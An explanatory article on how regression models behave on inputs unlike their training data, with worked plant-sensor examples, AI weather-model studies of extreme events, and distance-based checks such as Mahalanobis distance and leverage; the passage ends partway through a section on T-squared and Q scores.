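# Regression models on inputs outside their training data: measuring distance and flagging unreliable outputs

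## What a regression model learns, and when an input is new to it

A regression model is a mathematical rule that computes a number from an input, such as a temperature from sensor readings, a crystal's stiffness from its structure, or a house's price from its size and location. A fitting procedure derives the rule from training data, which consists of past inputs whose correct outputs are known. The model returns a number for any input in the right format, even one very unlike the training data, and that number can look plausible even when it is badly wrong. Engineers therefore often run a second component alongside the model, which measures how far each new input is from the training data and flags outputs that should be checked before use.

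Suppose a plant circulates cooling water and has a flow sensor and a pressure sensor, but no permanent thermometer at the outlet. For a few weeks engineers attach a temporary thermometer and record several thousand sets of flow, pressure and outlet temperature. Flow in this record runs from 40 to 60 litres per second and pressure from 5 to 7 bar, and the two rise together, by about 0.1 bar for each extra litre per second. The simplest model has three coefficients:

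temperature = a + b × flow + c × pressure

Fitting means choosing a, b and c to minimize the squared gap between the formula's output and the recorded temperature, averaged over the whole record. If the fitted formula is 90 − 0.5 × flow + 2 × pressure, a flow of 50 and a pressure of 6 give 77 °C. A neural network has thousands or millions of coefficients instead of three, but it is fitted on the same principle. After fitting, the engineers remove the thermometer, freeze the coefficients and use the formula to estimate the temperature.

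Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, calls a model static when it does not keep learning in use. A static model is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. This does not make the output accurate. If the formula is 15 degrees off at some combination of flow and pressure, it will be 15 degrees off whenever that combination recurs with the same true temperature.

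It may seem odd, then, to speak of a deterministic model's probability of failure. The chance lies in which inputs arrive. Pai defines the probability as a sum:

P(failure) = the sum of P(x) over every input x for which the output is incorrect

A regression model's output is incorrect if it differs from the true value by more than a chosen tolerance, such as 2 °C. The number of incorrect outputs can grow without any change in the model if the plant starts to produce more of the inputs that the model already got wrong.

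### What test error measures

Before fitting, engineers usually set part of the record aside, and afterwards they compute the model's error on that part. The quantity they want is the generalisation error, the expected loss over the distribution of inputs and outputs in use:

R(f) = E[ loss( f(x), y ) ]

Here f(x) is the model's output, y is the true value, and the loss could be the absolute difference between them. *Cross-validation* (2021) describes the target as the fitted model's average error on a test set of infinite size. A real test set gives only an estimate of this error, and the estimate is good only if the test data are representative of the data the model will be used on.

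Even then it takes a lot of data. Pai calculates that a network that detects no-entry signs at airports needs about 26,400 independent samples to keep the measured error rate within 0.012 of the true one, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger gap. Sensor readings taken a second apart are far from independent, so a plant's log is equivalent to fewer independent samples than it has rows.

The more serious limitation is that test error is an average. Suppose the cooling model has a mean absolute error of 0.5 °C on 1,000 test readings. The error could be 0.3 °C on 990 of them and 20.3 °C on the other ten, all taken just after a valve changeover. An operator who reads the output just after a changeover would then face an error of about 20 °C. If a new schedule puts half of all readings just after a changeover, the mean error rises to 10.3 °C, even though the model's coefficients and its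 error at each input haven't changed.

Conditions missing from the whole record are a worse problem, because no test reading samples them. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, makes this point about the usual practice of splitting one data set into a training part and a test part. A good result on the test part is evidence that the model fits the data, but not that it will behave as intended once deployed, since any systematic gap in the data is present in both parts. For example, if the engineers recorded only in spring, neither part will contain a reading from August.

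Existing methods can put an interval around each output that contains the truth at a chosen rate, such as 90%, but the rate holds on average over all possible inputs. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) discusses why exact guarantees for an individual input are impossible without assumptions about the underlying distribution. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) restates the result for continuous inputs, such as flow and pressure, where a method that kept the guarantee strictly, whatever the distribution, would have to return an interval too wide to be useful. Any useful claim about a single reading therefore rests on some assumption, usually that the truth varies smoothly enough for nearby training examples to be informative, which is why distance from the training data matters.

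### New inputs and changed relations

Four terms describe the ways in which use can depart from the training data.

| Term | Meaning | Example in the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution (OOD) input | An input unlikely to have come from the process that produced the training data | A pipe bursts, and pressure reads 2 bar at a flow of 55 |
| Extrapolation | Predicting for an input in a region the training data do not cover | The model returns a temperature for a flow of 75, though the record stops at 60 |
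| Covariate shift | A change in which inputs occur, while the true relation between input and output stays the same | Production rises, and flow sits between 58 and 60 all day |
| Concept shift | A change in the true relation between input and output | Scale builds up in the heat exchanger, and the same flow and pressure now go with hotter water |

Covariate shift changes p(x), the distribution of inputs, but not p(y|x), the distribution of outputs for a given input (notation from Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*). Concept shift does the reverse, so no score computed from inputs alone can detect a pure concept shift. Flow and pressure look exactly as they did before the scale built up, and only a new temperature measurement would reveal the change.

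In practice, some cases don't fit neatly into one category. A flow of 61 is strictly extrapolation, but a slightly longer record would probably have contained it, so it is hardly OOD. Hodge and colleagues list sensor faults among the causes of covariate shift, together with software that confuses Celsius and Fahrenheit. But a flow meter that starts to read 10% low shifts the readings and also changes what they mean. A reading of 50 now corresponds to a true flow of nearly 56, and to the temperature that goes with that flow.

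An input can be new to the model and still be within the plant's design. A system's operational design domain is the range of conditions it was designed for. If the plant's manual allows flows from 20 to 80, a flow of 30 is inside the domain but new to a model whose training data start at 40. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the difference with a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the design domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in too few training images for the detector to learn it. Poorly chosen training settings can also keep the detector from learning signs that were in the training images. Distance from the training data can't flag these errors, because the inputs are not new.

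Adelard calls an AI component's behaviour on data from outside the design domain "unspecified and unpredictable" because such a component has no complete written specification. The training data serve as the specification, so where there are no data, the required output is undefined. Adelard therefore wants any safety justification to cover the component's expected behaviour on data outside the range or the profile of its training set. A flow of 75 is outside the range, while a full day at 58 to 60 is outside only the profile.

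This matters for a nuclear plant. Adelard observes that plant faults and sensor failures typically make up a very small fraction of real operating data, yet they are often the moments when the plant relies most on the safety function. The model is likely to perform worst in those conditions.

### Why regression is harder than classification

A classification model sorts inputs into categories and usually outputs a probability for each. Probabilities spread evenly over several categories are a hint, though not a reliable one, that something is wrong. An ordinary regression model outputs only a number. At a flow of 75 and a pressure of 8.5, the cooling formula gives 69.5 °C, which looks as plausible as the 77 °C it gives in the middle of its training range. Only extreme errors are obvious from the output, such as the −148 °C the formula gives when the flow sensor is stuck at 500 and the pressure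 is 6.

*MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) describes the same difficulty in the search for new materials, where a regression model gives "little to no signal that it is extrapolating". Researchers have validated methods for flagging OOD inputs almost exclusively on image classification, and some of these methods use the class outputs directly. Yu and colleagues tried 15 detectors on regression networks, and all of them performed close to chance. One of the detectors normally combines a quantity from the network's inner layers with one from its class outputs, but on regression networks they could compute only the inner-layer part. The inner layers also differ, because a network trained for regression has no class boundaries to organise them around.

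Deciding what counts as out-of-distribution is harder in regression than in classification, where an unseen category is an obvious candidate. In regression the experimenter has to choose how to divide the data, and there is more than one way to do it. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) splits data sets on housing and wine quality at a threshold in the output value, whereas Yu and colleagues divide materials by composition and crystal structure. A detection result for regression therefore depends partly on the choice of division.

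Another problem, whichever detector is used, is that the true value is usually unknown when somebody uses the output. The cooling model exists because the thermometer is gone. Adelard argues more generally that if a conventional system could determine the correct output for every input, engineers would presumably deploy that system instead of the AI. At the moment of use, only the input, the model's internal values and the output are available.

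### Three meanings of "correlated with the training data"

People sometimes ask whether a new input "correlates with the training data", which can mean at least three things, each requiring a different calculation.

- *Resemblance to past examples* measures how close the new input lies to individual inputs in the training record.
- *Preserved relations between variables* measures whether the readings within the new input fit together as they did in training.
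- *Kernel correlation* measures how strongly the unknown true output at the new input should vary together with the output at each training point, according to a formula (the kernel) that the modeller has chosen.

In the plant, a reading can be new in one sense but not the other. At a flow of 50, the training record has pressures within, say, 0.1 bar of 6.0. A new reading with a flow of 50 and a pressure of 5.7 bar is close to past examples, since the flow is identical and the pressure differs by 0.3 bar out of a range of 2. But that difference is three times the usual scatter, so the relation between flow and pressure no longer holds, perhaps because of a leak. A reading with a flow of 75 and a pressure of 8.5 bar fits the old relation exactly but is far from every past example.

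Checking one variable at a time can miss relations between variables. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* includes an artificial data set, built on a non-linear formula, in which no single variable separates the out-of-distribution examples from the rest, so a detector has to use the variables' joint pattern.

A common kernel is exp(−d² / 2ℓ²), where d is the distance between two inputs and ℓ is a length the modeller sets or fits. If d is the difference in flow alone and ℓ is 5 litres per second, two inputs 5 litres per second apart have a correlation of 0.61. A flow of 75 is 15 away from the nearest recorded flow, so the correlation between them is 0.01. The correlation depends on an assumption about how smoothly temperature varies with flow, and is not calculated directly from the data. With an ℓ of 15, the same two points would have a correlation of 0.61.

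### The runtime monitor

A runtime monitor runs beside the model and checks whether each output is fit for use. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitors that check the operating conditions, monitors that reject inputs unlike the training data, and monitors that detect anomalies in the model's internal states or outputs. Every monitor takes the input, computes a score, compares the score with a threshold, and triggers an action if the score is too high. In the plant, the score could be the distance to the nearest training example, and the action could be to ignore the model and call an operator.

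*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and similar machines, recommends specifying for every monitored condition the assumption behind it, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to confirm or resolve the event. The deadline is easy to overlook, but a correct alarm is useless if it arrives after the last moment for safe intervention. The monitor itself can also fail, for example because its data is stale or its threshold is wrong.

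A monitor can make two kinds of mistake. It can reject a prediction that was accurate enough, which is a false alarm, or accept one that was not, which is a missed error. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 temperature outputs are off by more than the permitted 2 °C, and the monitor rejects 80 outputs, including 35 of those 50. It has produced 45 false alarms and 15 missed errors. A lower threshold would catch more of the missed errors but generally cause more false alarms. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes that, in robot monitors, a poorly calibrated threshold leads to too many of one or the other. Because no one can test a requirement for "a robust OOD detector", Hodge and colleagues advise engineers to write the requirement in numbers, as a false positive rate to achieve at a given true positive rate.

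These definitions concern the accuracy of the prediction, whereas much of the research literature scores detectors on a different task, separating OOD inputs from familiar ones. Yu and colleagues compared the network's average error on the two groups in 264 combinations of property, network and type of shift. The error was larger on the OOD materials in 153 of them. In the other 111, a monitor that rejected every OOD material would have discarded predictions that were, on average, at least as accurate as the ones it kept.

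## Why a fixed model gives unreliable outputs on new inputs

A model with frozen coefficients gives repeatable outputs, but nobody can predict its error on an input unlike any the engineers tested. Adelard considers it infeasible in most cases to assure a model that keeps learning in use, because its developers would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe. Freezing the model avoids that problem, but it also preserves whatever the model does in regions without training data.

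Training penalises errors only at the training inputs, so two functions that agree at those inputs have the same training error, however much they differ elsewhere. Which function training produces depends on the form of the model, such as whether it consists of steps, straight lines or smooth curves. For a neural network, it also depends on the random initial values of its coefficients.

### One curve, four models

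Suppose the true function is y = x², and the training data are eleven exact examples at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. At x = 3, where the true value is 9, four common kinds of model give four different predictions.

A regression tree sorts inputs into groups using thresholds and outputs the average of the training outputs in the group. A fully grown tree has one training example per group. Here, its last threshold is 0.95, halfway between the last two examples, so it outputs 1 for every input above 0.95, including 3. A random forest averages the outputs of many trees, so it can't exceed the largest training output either.

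The second model joins neighbouring examples with straight lines and continues the last line beyond the data. That line rises from 0.81 to 1 over a step of 0.1, a slope of 1.9, so at x = 3 the model gives 1 + 1.9 × 2 = 4.8.

The third is a Gaussian process, which starts from a mean that the modeller chooses (here zero) and adjusts it according to the kernel correlation between the new input and each training input. With the kernel from the previous section and a length ℓ of 0.2, the correlation between x = 3 and the nearest example, x = 1, is exp(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²². The adjustment is therefore negligible, and the output is practically 0. A Gaussian process also computes a variance, which would be large here.

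The last model is the least-squares line, y = x − 0.15. Its error on each example is at most 0.15, although it does not pass through the examples.

| Model | Output at x = 0.52 (truth 0.27) | Output at x = 3 (truth 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully grown regression tree | 0.25 | 1 |
| Straight pieces, last slope continued | 0.27 | 4.8 |
| Gaussian process, zero mean, ℓ = 0.2 | about 0.27 | about 0 |
| Least-squares line | 0.37 | 2.85 |

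The first three models fit the training data exactly and give nearly the same outputs between the training examples, but at x = 3 their outputs range from 0 to 4.8. All four models' outputs there are too low, so even their full range does not include the true value. Running a model again would not reveal the error, because each model is deterministic.

A fifth model, a + bx + cx², would fit the examples exactly and return the correct value of 9 at x = 3, because its form matches the true function. The eleven examples cannot show that this form is right beyond their range. If the true curve followed x² up to x = 1 and then stayed flat, the training data would be identical, but the tree would be right at x = 3 and the quadratic would be off by 8. Choosing which form to trust requires knowledge from outside the data, such as a physical law.

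### Neural networks outside their data

Many neural networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network of these units computes a function made of finitely many linear pieces, so its output eventually follows a straight line as the input moves away from the data in a fixed direction. Having finitely many pieces does not by itself determine how far from the data this begins.

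Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, show that it happens early. Their theorem concerns a network f with two layers and an input t·v, which moves outward from the origin along a direction v as t grows. For any further step h,

f(t·v + h·v) − f(t·v) → β × h

where the slope β depends on the training data and the direction. The slope comes within ε of its final value once t is of the order of 1/ε. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network trained in infinitesimally small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, Xu and colleagues fitted straight lines to the outputs outside the training range, and the lines always explained more than 99% of the variation.

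For the curve above, a network that fits x² well up to x = 1 might continue along the tangent at that point, 2x − 1. Its error would then be x² − (2x − 1) = (x − 1)², which is 4 at x = 3 and 81 at x = 10. Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

Networks extrapolated well when the true function was linear, but only with suitable training data. Xu and colleagues prove that a two-layer network recovers a linear function everywhere, given enough examples, if the training inputs extend from the origin in every direction. Networks extrapolated much worse when one input stayed constant throughout training or some inputs took only negative values. The cooling plant's raw readings would fail this condition, since flow and pressure are never negative. Subtracting each variable's average would center the readings on the origin, but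 few would lie in directions that break the usual relation between flow and pressure.

How a network extrapolates depends on the function its units apply. Networks with S-shaped tanh units extrapolated tanh curves when the training range was wide enough, but did not extrapolate other functions. With units that square their input, two-layer networks extrapolated quadratics well, but four-layer networks did not, because extra layers produce higher powers. Xu and colleagues had more success with networks that operate on graphs and have a suitable non-linear step, such as taking a minimum, built into their structure. These networks could find shortest paths in graphs larger than any in training, but someone had to know the right form in advance, as with the quadratic model above.

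### Equally accurate models that disagree

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a related problem with test scores in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in deployment.

The cooling plant gives a small example. In the training record, pressure stays within about 0.1 bar of 1 + 0.1 × flow, so three quite different formulas fit almost equally well:

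- temperature = 90 − 0.5 × flow + 2 × pressure
- temperature = 92 − 0.3 × flow
- temperature = 95 − 3 × pressure

On readings that follow the usual relation, the formulas differ by at most 0.5 °C, which is within the permitted error of 2 °C. When a pipe bursts and pressure drops to 2 bar at a flow of 55, they give 66.5, 75.5 and 89 °C. With thousands of readings, least squares could probably still distinguish the formulas using the small scatter in pressure. A network with millions of coefficients can fit the same data about equally well in many more ways, and which fit training produces can depend on the network's random starting point.

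Xu and colleagues connect this to their condition on directions. If every camel in the training photographs is in a desert, some combinations of features are missing, and a network may extrapolate incorrectly to a camel somewhere else. More photographs of camels in deserts would not supply the missing combinations.

### Drift towards a constant

There is evidence that networks are less erratic than this suggests. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that outputs often move towards one fixed value as inputs become less like the training data. This value is close to the optimal constant solution, the single output that would minimise the training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For squared error, the optimal constant solution is the average training output, which is 0.35 in the curve example.

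They tested this on eight data sets of images and text, with three loss functions and two families of network. To measure how unusual a test set was, they trained a small model to tell it apart from the training set. A score of 0.5 meant the small model could not distinguish them, and a score of 1 meant it always could. As the score rose, the main network's outputs came closer to the constant.

Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the network's inner layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds constants. After training, the weights respond mainly to directions in which the training examples vary. Less of an unfamiliar input's signal lies in those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the constants dominate the output. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) show in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*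 that networks learn this constant output before they learn to use the input, which may explain why the constants end up encoding that output.

This finding doesn't contradict the straight lines of Xu and colleagues, because the two concern different kinds of novelty. Xu and colleagues move an input ever further from the origin. Kang and colleagues study inputs with many dimensions, such as rotated or noisy images, which can be unfamiliar without being large. Their mathematical analysis only covers inputs up to a fixed size. Their results therefore don't imply that the output would drift back to the average for a large input, such as a flow reading of 500 from a stuck sensor.

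The evidence for regression is also narrow, because only two of the eight data sets have continuous outputs, and both consist of images. Kang and colleagues report exceptions, including adversarial inputs (inputs altered deliberately to cause errors), and say they cannot yet characterise when the drift will occur.

Designers can use this drift towards a constant output where it occurs. Kang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A network that ignored its input would do best to abstain, so the drift made the classifier more cautious. An ordinary temperature model has no option to abstain. If its outputs drift during a fault, they drift towards the average training temperature, the value least likely to alarm an operator. A model that also outputs a standard deviation is better placed, because in Kang and colleagues'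 image experiments the predicted variance grew as the inputs became less familiar.

### Storms removed from the training data

Weather forecasting offers a test at a much larger scale. FourCastNet, an AI weather model, is a regression model that takes 20 variables describing the global atmosphere and predicts their values six hours later. Feeding each output back in as the next input extends the forecast over several days. The training data come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

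In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether FourCastNet could learn about the strongest tropical cyclones from weaker ones. To create grey swans, which are events that are physically possible but absent from the record, they deleted strong storms from the ERA5 data for 1979–2015 and retrained the model. They measured a storm's strength by its lowest sea-level pressure, where lower means stronger, and trained five networks from different random starting points on each of five training sets.

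| What the team removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random 25% of samples, but no strong storms | About the same |
| Every sample with tropical pressure below 988 hPa (roughly Categories 3–5), also about 25% | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| Such samples in the Western Pacific only, or in the North Atlantic only | Storms in that basin intensify, many to well below 970 hPa |

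The test set was the 20 storms of 2018–2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, roughly Category 5. Each version of the model produced 5,100 forecasts from slightly varied starting conditions. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all forecasts from the full model and the random-removal model reached 970 hPa. Every forecast from the model trained without strong storms showed Lee weakening at first and kept its pressure above 980 hPa for the whole five days. When Sun and colleagues started this model from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it forecast weakening. A few of its forecasts across the 20 storms reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable.

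The random-removal model's results rule out training set size as the cause. A violation of physical laws is also unlikely to be the cause, because all versions failed to keep the balance between wind and pressure near a storm's centre, and the full model was no better at this than the one trained without strong storms. The two models differed in whether their training data included comparable storms.

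The usual test scores did not reveal any of this. The versions had similar accuracy on global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones, and even forecast the paths of the strong storms about equally well. But the version trained without strong storms forecast a Category 5 storm as a moderate Category 3, and nothing in this plausible forecast indicated an error.

That model's training data still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help, because wind and pressure are related differently in those storms. Strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help, since the model trained without strong Western Pacific storms forecast three of 13 storms in that basin about as well as the full model did.

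Sun and colleagues expected similar failures in other AI weather models, which learn in much the same way, but they tested only FourCastNet and only cyclones. They propose generating the missing storms as one remedy. Researchers would use an AI model to quickly estimate which runs of a physics-based simulation are heading towards a rare event, focus the simulation on those runs, and add the resulting storms to the AI model's training data. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that the team still favours this kind of loop between the two types of model.

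### Record-breaking weather

A second line of research compares existing models on real extremes without retraining them. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026; preprint August 2025), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, against HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They counted a value on land as a record if it was more extreme than every ERA5 value from 1979 to 2017 for the same place and calendar month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020.

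Over all weather, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. In record-breaking weather, HRES was better at almost all lead times, with the biggest gap in short forecasts. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather went beyond the record, as if each forecast had a soft cap near the local maximum in the training data. The regression tree in the earlier example has a hard cap. It outputs 1 for any large x, so its error is the amount by which the true value exceeds 1. HRES's errors grew much less. It solves equations for the motion of the atmosphere, which still apply in unprecedented weather.

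Several papers in 2026 dispute what this comparison shows. A model trained to minimise squared error should output the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 30% chance of 41 °C tomorrow and a 70% chance of 35 °C, the best output under squared error is 36.8 °C. If the temperature then reaches 41 °C and breaks a record of 39 °C, the forecast will look like a failure to extrapolate, even if it reflects the exact odds. HRES instead simulates one possible course of the weather, so its forecast may be too high or too low.

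Scoring forecasts only on days when a record occurred adds to the problem, because it doesn't penalise a model for forecasting records that never happen. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, whose second author led the original comparison, counted both kinds of error for 2022. Their results for heat records were:

| Model | Share of actual records not forecast | Share of forecast records that did not occur | Records forecast per actual record |
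|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES missed fewer records partly because it forecast so many. It again had the lowest error on days when records occurred, but all the AI models beat it at longer lead times under a score that also counts false forecasts of records. That score weights false forecasts more heavily than misses. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) first corrects each model's systematic errors and then measures how much information remains in the forecasts. GraphCast outperformed HRES on that measure for every variable, type of record and lead time tested.

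Zhang and colleagues had already addressed part of this objection in the original comparison. They also scaled the forecasts up and down to trade off missed records against false ones, and HRES still performed better than the AI models. The ranking evidently depends on the measure, and a user who fears a missed heatwave more than a false warning has reason to prefer HRES to the AI models in the table.

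Newer models avoid the averaging problem by producing an ensemble, a set of different possible forecasts. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two of them, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble for 2022. Depending on lead time, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. A simple statistical correction to the physics ensemble cut this to 9–16%, so many of its misses came from forecasts that were too similar to one another. Even after correction, its probabilities for records were less accurate than those of the AI models.

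The results also depend on the reference data. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the European Centre's operational analysis, which contains 795,818 records. ERA5 contains 622,799, and only 317,268 are in both. When judged against ERA5, the physics ensemble gave better probabilities than the AI models for records three days ahead. When judged against 5,778 weather stations, the AI models again did better, although about half of the station records were hotter than any of their forecasts. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three probabilistic AI models on 178 cyclones. The two operational models had a larger advantage over the physics ensemble near cyclones than over the whole globe, but the cyclone intensities they forecast stayed close to those in ERA5.

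These results weaken the claim that physics-based models are always better at forecasting records. They do not overturn Sun and colleagues' finding, because none of these comparisons removed anything from the training data. Wessel and colleagues say that their results don't rule out limits to extrapolation and recommend removal experiments to complement their own approach.

A local record is also an imperfect sign that an input is new to the model. Zhang and colleagues identify records from the weather at the time being forecast, but the model's input is the global atmosphere hours or days earlier, which may have been ordinary. A temperature unprecedented in one place may be common a few hundred kilometres away. GraphCast predicted the unprecedented rainfall in Dubai in 2024 well, possibly because similar storms had occurred in other regions. Sun and colleagues therefore suggest judging novelty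 on global fields and checking whether dynamically similar events exist anywhere in the training data.

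## Checking an input against the ranges and correlations of the training data

The simplest check for whether an input is new compares each variable with its lowest and highest values in the training data. Other checks also use the correlations between variables, so they can detect a combination of values that never occurred in training, even when each value is ordinary by itself.

An example training set has 100 points, each with readings from two sensors. The readings are standardised, so a reading of 2 is two standard deviations above that sensor's average. The sensors have a correlation of 0.95, so their readings nearly always rise and fall together. Both sensors' readings range from −2.5 to 2.5, a typical span for 100 normally distributed readings.

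Two new inputs arrive, (2, 2) and (2, −2). In the first, both sensor readings are high, which fits the training data. In the second, one is high and the other is low, and nothing like this occurred in training.

### Ranges and convex hulls

Both inputs pass a range check, because 2 and −2 are inside the range of each sensor. The check is still useful because it needs only two comparisons per variable, shows which sensor is at fault, and catches gross errors such as a flow reading stuck at 500.

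With many variables, a range check also rejects ordinary inputs. If a sensor has 100 training readings, a new reading from the same process has a 2 in 101 chance, or about 2%, of being the lowest or highest of the 101 and so falling outside the training range. With 50 such sensors that vary independently, about 63% of ordinary inputs fall outside the range of at least one.

The convex hull is a tighter boundary than the ranges. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around all the training points. An input is inside the hull if it equals a weighted average of the training inputs, where the weights add up to 1 and none is negative. A standard optimisation routine can search for such weights. For the two sensors, the hull is a narrow strip along the diagonal. The input (2, −2) is far outside it, and (2, 2) is probably inside, depending on the 100 training points.

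*Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) proposes using the convex hull of the training data to test whether a model is interpolating or extrapolating, but finds the test useless when there are more variables than training points. Two points define only a line and three define a plane, so 100 points in a space of 200 variables span at most 99 dimensions. Even slight noise puts a new input outside those dimensions, and therefore outside the hull.

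More training points help less than one might expect. An input outside the training range of any one variable is also outside the hull, so with 50 independent sensors and 100 training points, the hull check rejects at least the same 63% of ordinary inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives a geometric reason: in many dimensions, nearly all of a shape's volume is close to its boundary. Shrinking a square's sides by 10% around its centre leaves 81% of its area, but shrinking a 50-dimensional cube the same way leaves only 0.5% of its volume.

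Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than 100 dimensions, a new input almost surely falls outside the convex hull of the training data. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that image classification requires significant extrapolation even when 64 numbers represent each image. Yet image classifiers are often right about new images, so being outside the hull is a poor sign of error. Balestriero and colleagues also question whether extrapolation, defined this way, indicates how well a model will perform.

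An input's distance to the hull may be more informative than whether it is inside or outside. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) compares CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with a version with randomly shuffled pixel values. Test images are outside the training hull in both versions, but the unshuffled images are much closer to it. For everyday monitoring, though, a hull check is practical only with a few variables.

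### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from the centre of the training data, relative to how much the data vary in that direction. Its square is

D² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

where x is the input, m is the average training input, and S is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each variable varies and how each pair varies together. For two standardised sensors with readings a and b and a correlation of 0.95, this simplifies to

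D² = (a + b)² / 3.9 + (a − b)² / 0.1

The two sensors move together, so in the training data the sum of their readings has a variance of 3.9 and the difference has a variance of only 0.1. For (2, 2), the sum is 4 and the difference is 0, so D² is 16 / 3.9, or 4.1. For (2, −2), the sum is 0 and the difference is 4, so D² is 16 / 0.1, or 160. Both inputs have the same Euclidean distance from the centre, 2.83.

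If the training data are normally distributed, 99% of ordinary inputs with two variables have a D² below 9.2. With that limit, the monitor accepts (2, 2) and rejects (2, −2). The 9.2 limit applies when the averages and the correlation are known exactly. Estimating them from 100 points raises it to about 9.9, which doesn't change either result. The limit also rises with the number of variables, reaching about 76 for 50 variables. A 99% limit rejects 1% of ordinary inputs, which at one reading per second averages 36 false alarms an hour.

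The calculation depends on clean training data. Suppose a sensor fault put two readings of (2, −2) among the 100 training points. They would inflate the variance of the difference, and the D² of a new (2, −2) would drop from 160 to about 37. With ten such readings, D² would be about 8, and the monitor would fail to flag the fault.

Here x holds the raw readings, but researchers also apply this formula to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent an input in a network's inner layers.

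### Leverage and the error of a linear model

For a linear regression model, the Mahalanobis distance is directly related to the uncertainty of a prediction. The link is leverage, which measures how much an input's position inflates the variance of its prediction:

h = 1/n + D² / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of training points. With 100 points, the leverage is 0.05 at (2, 2) and 1.63 at (2, −2). The customary limit is 3p/n, where p is the number of coefficients including the constant. This is three times the average leverage of the training points. A linear model with two sensors has three coefficients, so its limit here is 0.09. That corresponds to a D² of about 7.9, which is slightly stricter than the 99% limit above.

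The standard error of a new prediction is

s × √(1 + h)

where s is the typical scatter of the true values around the fitted model. The 1 under the square root accounts for that scatter, and h accounts for uncertainty in the coefficients. If s is 0.5 °C, the standard error is 0.51 °C at (2, 2) and 0.81 °C at (2, −2).

The second figure may seem low for an input so far from the training data because the calculation assumes that (2, −2) is a real state of the plant and that temperature still depends on the two readings in the same linear way. If a broken sensor produced the −2, the input is wrong and the error could be far larger than 0.81 °C.

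The formula also fails if the true relation is not linear. For example, the least-squares line fitted earlier to eleven points on y = x² between 0 and 1 gives 2.85 at x = 3, where the true value is 9. The leverage there is 5.8, more than ten times the limit of 0.55, so it correctly flags the input. But the scatter around the line is only about 0.1, so the standard error is 0.25 and the usual 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 3.4, far below 9. The formula accounts for uncertainty in the slope of the line but not for the line being the wrong shape.

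### T-squared and Q

The Mahalanobis distance becomes unreliable when many variables are closely related. The formula divides the squared deviation in each direction by the variance of the training data in that direction. If hundreds of sensors nearly duplicate one another, some of these variances are close to zero and consist mostly of noise, which the division magnifies. If there are more variables than training points, some variances are exactly zero and D² cannot be computed.

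Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the training data vary most. For the two sensors, the main direction is the diagonal on which both readings are equal. The variance along this diagonal is 1.95, or 97.5% of the total, and the variance at right angles to it is 0.05. An engineer who keeps only the main direction can describe most inputs with one number instead of two.

The monitor then computes two scores. Hotelling's T-squared is the squared Mahalanobis distance within the directions kept:

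T² = the sum of tᵢ² / λᵢ over the directions kept

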